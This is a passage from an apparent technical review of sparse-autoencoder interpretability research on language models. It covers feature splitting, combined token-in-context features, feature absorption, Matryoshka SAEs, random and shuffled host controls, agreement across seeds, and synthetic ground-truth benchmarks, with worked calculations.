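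Bricken and colleagues explain these features as the result of merging. They propose that the model has many features for " P" in different contexts, with different effects on the prediction, and that a small dictionary combines them. Larger dictionaries do contain a variety of " P" features, but the team found these by hand rather than through the similarity measure. The example therefore shows that narrower features exist, but it is weaker evidence that they came from the broad one.

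*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million features from five larger models. Single-token features, which respond to one token and its variants, are concentrated in layer 0, and they become much rarer with scale among SAEs on the residual stream. An early layer, like Model A's only MLP, is close to the token embeddings, which may be a second reason why such features are common. A host model with shuffled weights also yields many single-token features, so these features do not all require a hidden family of narrower ones.

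### A hundred versions of "the"

As the dictionary grows, features for a token in a particular context often replace features for the token or the context alone. The A/4 dictionary has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. There are similar groups of features for "a", "of" and full stops. The team hadn't expected this.

It makes sense for a model to have separate features for "die" in German, where it is an article, and in English, where it is a verb or noun. It is less clear why a model would need a separate feature for "the" in physics when it could have one feature for "the" and another for physics. Either the model stores the combination, or it stores the two parts separately and the SAE's sparsity penalty joins them.

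The argument that the host stores the combination starts from the logits. Separate features can only add their effects. Suppose that "the" adds 2 to the logit of every noun and that physics adds 2 to every physics word. With four candidates that start out equal, the result is:

| Next word | Separate features | One combined feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 4 | 4 |
| garden | 2 | 0 |
| oscillates | 2 | 0 |
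| sings | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "Lagrangian" | 78% | 95% |

The separate features also raise "garden", a noun, and "oscillates", a physics word. A combined feature can raise only the word that fits both. Bricken and colleagues believe the host uses such combinations at least to some extent. They also point out that an MLP is well suited to detecting when several things are true at once. Just adding the effects of a token and its context wouldn't require one.

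The argument against starts from the SAE's loss. Let a be the direction for "the" and b the direction for physics, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. When both are active at strength 1, the activations are a + b (leaving out the constant offset). An SAE can reproduce this vector exactly in two ways:

two features: 1 · a + 1 · b, with an L1 cost of 1 + 1 = 2

one feature: √2 · (a + b)/√2, with an L1 cost of √2 ≈ 1.41

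Dividing by √2 gives the combined direction a length of one, as the training method requires. Both solutions have zero error, but the combination's penalty is about 29% lower, so training favors it. The reduction grows with the number of parts, because k perpendicular features have a total penalty of k separately and √k together. It shrinks if the directions are similar. With a cosine similarity of 0.5 between a and b, the combined feature has a penalty of √3, or about 1.73. Penalizing the number of active features instead of using L1 would still favor the combination, since it uses one feature instead of two.

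Combinations take up more of the dictionary than separate features. A hundred tokens and a hundred contexts need 200 separate features but 10,000 combined ones, so only a large dictionary has room for most combinations. The L1 explanation therefore also predicts that token-in-context features multiply as the dictionary grows, and the growth alone can't show whether that explanation is right. The specific predictions of the features in A/2 can't show this either, because a feature for "the" in machine learning would promote "dataset" even if its direction were just the sum of two simpler ones. A better test would be to compare the feature's logit weights with those of the sum and look for an effect that addition can't explain.

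### Is there a final set of features?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of true features that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find. Smaller dictionaries would represent roughly the same information with less specific features. Choosing the right size would then matter less than it seems, and a small dictionary could serve as a summary of a large model.

They also raised the conflicting possibility that some things a model represents may vary continuously, so that their directions form a curve or surface instead of a set of separate points. If the directions form a circle, for example, and one feature is active at a time, n evenly spaced features leave a worst-case squared error of sin²(180°/n), which is about 0.15 for 8 features and 0.04 for 16. Each doubling reduces the error, but no finite number of features brings it to zero, so splitting would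 continue indefinitely.

On model A, the researchers were still finding more and rarer features at the largest dictionary sizes. Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues got a different result in *Reading The Dictionary*. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 1.8 billion tokens, mostly web text with some Wikipedia in several languages, and then trained SAEs of six sizes on it, from 512 to 16,384 features. Individual features became rarer as the dictionary grew, as splitting predicts. But the number of active features stayed roughly constant, and nearly all the additional features were dead or active on fewer than one token in a million.

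This plateau could mean that the host had no more features to find, or that training failed to make use of the larger dictionaries. The earlier results on dead features show that the second can happen. Ayonrinde and colleagues used Anthropic's resampling method but don't report the amount of SAE training data or the strength of the penalty, so their result is weak evidence for a natural limit.

### New features and old ones recombined

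The most direct comparison of dictionary sizes comes from larger models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They then used a method they call stitching, which adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a feature improves the reconstruction, it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

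Adding a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one tended to improve the reconstruction if the feature's cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, so the researchers classified such features as novel. In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features were novel compared with the SAE half its size. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a close match, so ordinary variation between training runs can't account for most of the novel ones.

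One novel feature in the larger SAE responds to "make sure". The most similar features in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error is 0.48 higher than the larger one's when this feature is inactive and 0.77 higher when it is active, so the smaller SAE is missing something specific to that phrase.

With the cutoff alone, a combination of existing directions could be counted as new. A direction made of three equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each part, well below 0.7. Checking the change in reconstruction error guards against this, because adding a combination whose parts are already present should usually increase the error.

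These results show that a small dictionary leaves out some of what a large one captures, rather than only representing it more coarsely. Leask and colleagues again found both novel and familiar features in a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, when they compared dictionaries of size 16,384 and 32,768, although the cutoff that best separated the two kinds of feature was 0.4 in that model.

Many of the other features were combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. Six features, one for each color and shape, can describe any colored shape using two at a time. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It reconstructed each direction from a dictionary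 of only 2,304 parts, using four on average. The meta-SAE decomposed the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

A language model could use the parts to pick the original feature out of five descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing the parts with their closest matches from that SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

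This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, as the L1 calculation predicts, but it doesn't prove that the combinations are nothing more than their parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remainder could include something the host stores specifically about Einstein. Both of Bricken and colleagues' explanations may be partly right.

In a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team reported that it kept finding interpretable features but still lacked clear evidence that they were the true ones or that it had found them all. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task. In their tests of how well a single feature could identify a property such as the sentiment of a review, the best size varied with the dataset.

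### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that broad features are often unreliable, whereas under the conjecture they should be reliable even if they lack detail. The problem arises when one true feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always implies a word that starts with S. An SAE can then learn a feature that responds to words starting with S except "short", and a feature for "short" that includes the direction for starting with S. The researchers call this feature absorption.

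They first produced it in artificial data with four perpendicular true features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. An SAE with four features recovered all of them when they occurred independently. They then made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one. The SAE's feature for the common one switched off whenever the rarer one was present, and its feature for the rarer one pointed along the sum of both directions.

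The L1 calculation explains this result too. For these two true features, the average cost per input is

separate: 0.25 · 1 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.30

absorbed: 0.20 · 1 + 0.05 · √2 ≈ 0.27

Separate features for "the" in different contexts take up extra room in the dictionary, but absorption does not. The SAE needs two features with or without absorption, so absorption can occur even when the dictionary is exactly the right size. Absorption can reduce the number of active features because the rarer feature never occurs without the common one. If the rarer feature did occur alone, the SAE would need a third feature to represent those cases.

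In an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. They had also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction for starting with S. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount to the S direction.

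The researchers then asked the model for the word's first letter and removed the "short" feature, which affected the answer far more than removing any other feature. When they took the probe's direction out of the feature beforehand, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the part of the feature that represented that the word starts with S.

Absorption is harder to notice than an ordinary split. In another Gemma SAE, one feature responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L", and the split is clear to anyone who looks at both. With absorption, the broad feature keeps its apparent meaning but doesn't activate on a few cases that seem arbitrary. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and their results suggest that changing the dictionary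 size or the sparsity isn't enough to prevent it. *SAEBench* (2025) extends their measure to partial absorption and to cases where several features share the absorbed part, because manual inspection had found examples that the original measure missed.

All the language models in these tests have many layers, but the incentive for absorption should be the same in a one-layer model. In model A, the main Arabic-script feature is inactive on the prefix "al-", while another Arabic feature is active there. This looks like absorption, but Bricken and colleagues did not test whether the second feature includes the direction of the first.

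### Matryoshka SAEs

One remedy changes the training objective so that broad features must work without the narrow ones. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and reconstructs the activations several times, using only the first m features each time. In the notation used earlier, and as *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes the method, each reconstruction is

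x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = b_d + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m

where m takes a series of increasing values up to the full dictionary. Training reduces the error of all these reconstructions together. The early features have to describe every input with little capacity, which favors general features, and the later ones add detail.

The example of two perpendicular true features shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest reconstruction uses only the feature for the common direction a, and the target is a + b because the rarer direction b is also present. If that feature stays active, it reproduces a and leaves a squared error of 1. If absorption has switched it off, the reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. Absorption still lowers the L1 penalty by 0.59, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it reduces the total loss only when the penalty is very strong.

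*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests the method on artificial data with a known hierarchy. In a standard SAE, the directions for broad features and their narrower versions overlapped heavily. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with only slight overlap, and its broad features stayed active whichever narrow ones were present. The training objective may contribute to the remaining overlap, because a broad feature that must reconstruct inputs without the narrow ones can reduce its error by shifting its direction slightly toward those that often occur with it.

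According to the summary in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs on large language models greatly reduce absorption and produce fewer combined features, with slightly worse reconstruction. The researcher still has to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries. If a broad feature and its narrower version first appear in the same nested dictionary, no reconstruction includes one without the other, and the original incentive for absorption should return.

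## Whether the features come from the model, the data or the autoencoder

A feature that responds only to Arabic script may have a clear meaning because the host model learned to represent Arabic. The meaning could also come from the data alone. Arabic letters appear almost exclusively next to each other, so the activations of any network that processes the text might reflect this pattern. Or the meaning may depend on the SAE, because its training favors rarely active directions. The SAE might also have divided the same activations differently if its training had started from a different initialization.

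Researchers can test these explanations by changing one part of the setup and keeping the rest fixed. If equally clear features appear when the transformer's weights are random, its training isn't needed to explain them. If a feature disappears when the SAE starts from a different random seed, it depends on the SAE. Researchers can also check a feature's effect on the transformer's prediction, which is independent of the SAE's training. But several of these tests need a measure of how clear a feature's meaning is, and those measures have problems too.

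### Ratings by a person

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any metric they had. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features from A/1 and neurons from model A without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each from the text that activated it and the tokens it promoted, and then gave points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
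| Strongly active tokens fit the interpretation | 0–5 |
| Promoted tokens fit the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Promoted tokens that don't fit are clearly separated from the rest by the size of the effect | 0–1 |
| The interpretation is specific | 0–3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because the single extra point is available only if some promoted tokens don't fit.

The team divided each activation range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals. Jermyn separately scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median for feature intervals was 12 out of 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Jermyn was the only rater and had helped to write the rubric, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed with him, but a 12-point gap is hard to attribute to one person's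 taste.

Looking only at the strongest activations would have made the neurons seem more specific than they are. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on French text, 6 on academic citations and 5 on HTTP requests. Its 20 strongest examples could all be French, and a rater would call it a French neuron even if most of the tokens that activate it were not French. Elhage and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness in their test of SoLU neurons.

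SAE features have the same problem to a lesser degree. Jermyn's interpretations fitted the strong intervals better than the weak ones, and the Arabic feature is much less specific at its weakest activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have learned directions at a slight angle to the ideal ones. A detector tilted by 10 degrees toward an unrelated, perpendicular feature would respond to that feature at sin 10°, or about 17% of its strength, producing weak activations that don't fit the detector's interpretation.

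### Ratings by a language model

To cover more features, the team used Claude 2. For each feature, Claude read 49 short examples, including some in which the tokens that activate the feature most strongly appeared in other contexts, and wrote a brief explanation. In a new conversation, Claude used only that explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token in 60 unseen texts of nine tokens each. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations. Claude scored significantly higher on features than on neurons.

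The result depends on the choice of test texts. Most features in A/1 are active on somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, so random texts would contain hardly any activations. The team therefore took half the texts from across the feature's active range. When they weighted the examples by how often such text occurs, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

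To see why, suppose that a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and that an explanation correctly identifies all of these tokens but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It then produces about ten false alarms for every hit. The weighted score is harsh, since a human reader might be satisfied with this explanation, but it does show that Claude's explanations were often not precise enough to predict when a rare feature would be active in ordinary text.

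Claude also used the explanations in the test of promoted tokens described earlier. The team left out each feature's ten most strongly promoted tokens because Claude had seen them when it wrote the explanation. Claude's median accuracy was 74% for features and 53% for neurons, a gap slightly wider than the one between the averages.

### A host with shuffled weights

These scores don't show whether the features reflect the host's training or just the data. To find out, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of the trained model A. Every matrix kept the same numbers, so any difference in the features had to come from how training had arranged them. The team then trained an SAE on the shuffled model and repeated the ratings.

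For the shuffled transformer, Claude's median accuracy on promoted tokens was 50%, the same as guessing. This was inevitable because the matrices between the MLP and the logits were shuffled too. Human ratings also favored the trained transformer. But in the automated test on activations, features from the shuffled transformer had a higher median score than those from the trained one.

The cause was a large number of features for single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. These features don't require a trained transformer. Each token still has its own fixed embedding after shuffling, so every occurrence of "span" sends a similar vector into the MLP, and an SAE can learn the resulting direction. These features are also the easiest to explain, since Claude only has to look for one token.

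The team therefore separated out the features whose 20 strongest examples all had their largest activation on the same token. The shuffled host had more of these than the trained host, and they were purer, often responding to the same token even at their weakest activations. Among the remaining features, those from the trained host scored higher than those from the shuffled host, which scored about as badly as neurons. Many of the shuffled host's remaining features responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team couldn't find interpretations that made much sense.

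Jermyn's ratings of the shuffled host fell into two similar groups, one at zero and one above it. The higher group still scored below the features of A/1 because the tokens its features promoted were meaningless. Without the points for promoted tokens, a perfectly clear feature can reach only 11.

A high automated score for a single-token feature is therefore not evidence that the host model has learned anything. The control supports the narrower claim that features for broader contexts, and sensible effects on the output, depend on training. Model A may still use its single-token features, and their logit weights could show that it does.

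### Random hosts with more layers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar control on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs reconstruct the residual stream. They are TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and instead keep the k largest feature activations on each token (k is usually 32 here) and set the rest to zero.

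The researchers made three kinds of random model. The first had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained matrices. The second was the same except that it kept the trained embedding and unembedding. The third was Pythia before its first training step. They also tested the trained model with its embeddings replaced by random noise, drawn again each time a token occurred, so the same token had a different vector each time.

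Each feature's score measured how well a language model, given an explanation of the feature, could judge whether the marked tokens in a text activated it. Scores were similar for trained and random hosts, especially for the larger models, but near chance with noisy embeddings. The noise leaves the trained weights in place and removes only the consistent link between a word and its vector, so high scores apparently depend on that link.

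The features themselves differed. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature in layer 12 responds to "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches or shoes. In a randomized version, one feature in layer 20 responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving". To measure this dependence on single words, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens:

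H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained hosts but stayed low in random hosts. Only trained hosts had features that were both spread over many tokens and well explained. The difference also appeared in the shuffled one-layer host once single-token features were set apart.

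Heap and colleagues write that automated scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers in the 2023 study, but that study's appendix reports the opposite for the overall median. Features from the trained transformer scored higher only when the comparison was limited to features that respond to more than one token.

Why should random networks yield sparse features at all? Part of the answer is that the data are already sparse, and multiplying by a random matrix doesn't change that. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, then

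Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries of z are active, and only the directions have changed, from the columns of D to those of WD. An SAE can look for the new directions as easily as the old ones. The nonlinear part of a network may add to the effect. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured Gaussian noise through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input was made of sparse features. Some apparent sparsity may therefore come from the architecture rather than from training or the text.

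Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites their paper under an earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title makes a narrower claim, about metrics, that fits the evidence better. Evidence from chess also counts against a broader reading, since Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare.

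### Two hosts trained from different seeds

If a feature exists only because of one transformer's initial weights, a second transformer trained on the same data from different initial weights shouldn't have it. Bricken and colleagues tested this with models A and B. The two models' neurons have no common order, so feature directions can't be compared number by number. Instead, they recorded each feature's activations on about 41 million tokens and, for every feature in A/1, found the feature in B/1 whose activations had the highest correlation with it.

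The median of these best correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way. The features in the case studies had higher correlations than most, at 0.92 for DNA and Hebrew, 0.91 for Arabic script and 0.85 for base64. A correlation of 0.72 leaves about half the variance unexplained, and half the features had a worse match. Several features in A/1 can also be matched to the same feature in B/1, so the method doesn't show that the two dictionaries correspond one to one.

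The Arabic features agree much less in their logit weights, which have a correlation of only 0.23. This figure covers the whole vocabulary, and most of the weights are interference that differs randomly between the hosts. Suppose that a feature deliberately promotes 0.3% of the tokens, with weights ten times the standard deviation of the interference. Even if two hosts agree perfectly on these tokens, the correlation is

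0.003 · 0.997 · 10² / (0.003 · 0.997 · 10² + 1) ≈ 0.23

These numbers are invented, but they show that the correlation can be low even when the two models agree fully on the tokens that matter. In the actual data, Arabic tokens have high weights in both models.

An even more extreme pair of features responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, where a full stop comes next. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Only the full stop has a large weight in both models. Other parts of the model may already have made the other tokens so unlikely that the feature's effect on them does not matter.

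To compare effects that matter in real text, the team multiplied each activation by the feature's logit weight for the token that actually came next:

attribution at position j = fᵢ(tⱼ) · vᵢ(tⱼ₊₁)

Here fᵢ(tⱼ) is the activation of feature i at token tⱼ, and vᵢ(tⱼ₊₁) is its logit weight for the following token. The similarity of two features measured this way closely tracked the similarity of their activations, so features active on the same text in both hosts also tended to help predict the same tokens.

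Agreement between A and B is good evidence that the features aren't an accident of initialization, but it can't show whether they come from the model or the data, because both transformers learned from the Pile. A single-token feature for "span" would probably appear in both, and in shuffled copies of both. Bricken and colleagues also found features similar to ones reported in other models, including the base64, hexadecimal and capital-letter neurons of SoLU models and a German detector from a six-layer model. Their features for regions such as Australia and Canada vaguely resemble neurons in models that process both images and text, but they found no clear counterpart to those models' emotion neurons. These resemblances extend to different architectures and data, but the team picked them out by eye, and they provide little evidence about the typical feature.

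### Two SAEs on the same host

If two SAEs trained on the same host learn different features, the host can't be the reason, because both SAEs receive the same kind of activations. Two hosts, however, can differ in what they have learned. The comparison of A/1 with B/1 changed the host, the SAE's seed and the sample of text together. A poor match between them could therefore mean that the hosts have different true features or, as Bricken and colleagues noted, that the two dictionaries split the same features differently.

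Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the SAE's random seed. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, doing this separately for encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

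Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Earlier studies found more agreement between training runs. Leask and colleagues found that nearly all features recur between SAEs of the same size on GPT-2, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the seed, even though the seed also changed the data sample. Paulo and Belrose point out that such studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. In their own tests, SAEs of that kind agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell as the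 dictionary grew.

All these trends favor A/1, a small ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and a long training run, so the 30% figure is probably too pessimistic for it. The same can't be assumed for A/5, which has as many features as the SAE on Llama. This is extrapolated from deeper models, not measured on model A.

Many features without a counterpart had good explanations, so they aren't necessarily noise, though on average they were harder to explain than shared ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature.

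Conversely, a result that recurs in every run is not due to chance, but it can still be an artifact of a bias that all the runs share. For example, the encoder direction shared by Nanda's ultralow-density features was nearly the same with two different seeds, but it may be only a by-product of the L1 penalty.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a milder interpretation. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE and found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Removing an unstable feature has little effect, and many of these features respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together,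 though, the unstable features occupy low-dimensional subspaces that recur between runs.

Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how this can happen. An SAE can reach any point in the plane by adding two neighboring arrows with suitable strengths. A second SAE could use three arrows halfway between those of the first. Each arrow would be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's definition the SAEs would share no features. But both would represent the plane equally well. If the host's activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set of arrows is more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed with artificial data that SAEs can recover such a subspace while the individual directions they learn vary with the seed.

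### How much data agreement requires

An SAE that has seen too little data might also learn unreliable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's method of pairing features. The results for Gemma 2 2B distinguish between features whose encoder and decoder merely point to the same partner and features that also pass the similarity threshold of 0.7:

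| Training vectors | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each token. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 25 million vectors, but the share of reproduced features was still rising at 50 million. Automated interpretability scores didn't improve consistently with more data.

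Conmy judged his training experiments with GELU-1L by L0 and loss recovered. Even where these scores had levelled off, the features could still have been changing. This is less of a concern for Model A's SAEs, which were trained on far more data.

The percentages may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs the researchers list, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so the runs probably shared a starting point.

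More data also can't settle every disagreement between SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data eventually learns the same features as one trained on all of it, but only if training finds the best solution and there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its features. The plane with three arrows has more than one best dictionary, so both SAEs could train on unlimited data and still learn different arrows.

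### Features that disappear when the text changes

Even within a single SAE, a feature may be less dependable than its label suggests. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun in "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after adding adjectives such as "yellow". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so we would expect the original features to stay active and new ones to join them. Sufficiently wide SAEs did almost exactly this on artificial data with known directions, but on language models the change in the set of active features didn't match people's judgments of how much the concept had changed.

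This kind of instability occurs with the same host and SAE, so differences between seeds can't explain it. It could arise from the combined features that sparsity encourages. For example, a feature for yellow tools may activate instead of the one for shovels, rather than alongside it. In a TopK SAE, the number of active features is fixed, so each newly active feature must replace another, whatever the host represents.

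## Tests on models whose true features are known

Nobody has a list of the features that model A uses, because its weights come from training rather than a design. When an SAE learns a direction for Arabic script, researchers can check which text activates it and which tokens it promotes, but they can't compare it with the correct direction or count the features the SAE missed. For that, they need a case where they know the features in advance. They can generate artificial activations from directions they choose, as Conjecture did in 2022, or train a small network on artificial variables. They can also design a transformer whose neurons serve as the known features, or train one on a task with known rules.

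### Comparing learned directions with true ones

The usual score looks up, for each true direction tᵢ, the SAE direction nearest to it:

recovery(tᵢ) = highest cos(tᵢ, dⱼ) over all j

The average over all true directions is the mean max cosine similarity. To count recovered features, researchers set a bar, often 0.8 or 0.9.

For example, let the true directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let an SAE have learned (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The cosine similarities are:

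| True direction | Learned (0.8, 0.6) | Learned (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The first learned direction is nearest to both true ones, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. This average counts one learned direction twice. Some scores avoid this by matching each true direction to a different learned one, and many also ignore the sign. With both changes, each pair scores 0.8. But an SAE's activations are never negative, so it can't use (0.6, −0.8) to represent (0, 1), and ignoring the sign makes the score too high.

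A score also needs to be compared with the score expected by chance, which depends on the number of directions in the dictionary and the dimension of the space. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it.

### Synthetic activations

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test of this size. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them, with strengths around 1. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. All directions were equally common in one setting, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about one data point in 16 to one in 300,000.

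They tested TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has a learned threshold and outputs zero below it. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average vector and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs perfectly.

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered few of the true directions. When all directions were equally common, they recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for instance, had a match above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200. When frequencies varied, they recovered 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 99.9% when directions were equally common and 43% when frequencies varied.

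A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions. Take any vector and the nearest of 3,200 random directions, which has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with it. That direction accounts for 0.35², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. Now do the same with what is left, and continue until you have used 20 directions. The remainder is about

0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08

so 20 well-chosen directions explain about 92%, although they have nothing to do with how the vector arose. An ordinary SAE can't search step by step like this, because it computes all its activations at once. On the other hand, it can adapt its directions to the data during training. An explained variance of 70% is therefore no sign that it has found the true ones.

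The researchers think TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 active features on every input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. The result is still a little surprising, because the true number of active features varies between inputs, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, allows for that variation.

The directions in this test are also very crowded. With 20 directions active, the inner product of the data point with an inactive direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Dozens of inactive directions therefore reach 1, the typical value for an active one, and an encoder built from the true directions would produce many false positives. The absolute cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbor averages about 0.36. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a milder value of 0.15, which it estimates a billion features would produce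 in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Failure in the more crowded test may therefore be weak evidence about language models.

A second simplification is that the 3,200 features occur independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions and adds some of the structure of language. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" would require "dog", and "dog" would require "animal". Features directly under the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", can't be active together. Some features tend to occur together, and their frequencies vary widely. About 34 are active at a time. The researchers recommend SAEs with only 4,096 features, arguing that a real SAE always has fewer features than the model it is trained on.

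No SAE type scored perfectly here either. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions and activations best, despite poor reconstruction. With independent features, they had done no better than BatchTopK or JumpReLU. Their nested training objective suits hierarchical data, so the best-scoring SAE type depends on the structure researchers build into the data.

The benchmark also includes Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each from the remainder, much as in the calculation above. They reconstructed their inputs well but did not learn the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between feature directions. This result supports Bricken and colleagues' choice of a simple encoder.

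*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic model to test whether the benchmark scores researchers use on real models rise with recovery of the true features. It compares SAE features with true features by direction and also by activation, using the F1 score for the latter. If the true feature is present in 80% of the inputs that activate an SAE feature, but the SAE feature is active on only half the inputs that contain the true feature, its F1 is 2 · 0.8 · 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

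Tests on synthetic activations all rely on the assumption that the host model represents things as sparse sums of fixed directions. SAEs rest on the same assumption, so success in these tests is weak evidence that they work on real models. Bolik and colleagues got good results with 70 known directions, but those results did not carry over to language models.

### Random baselines on real models

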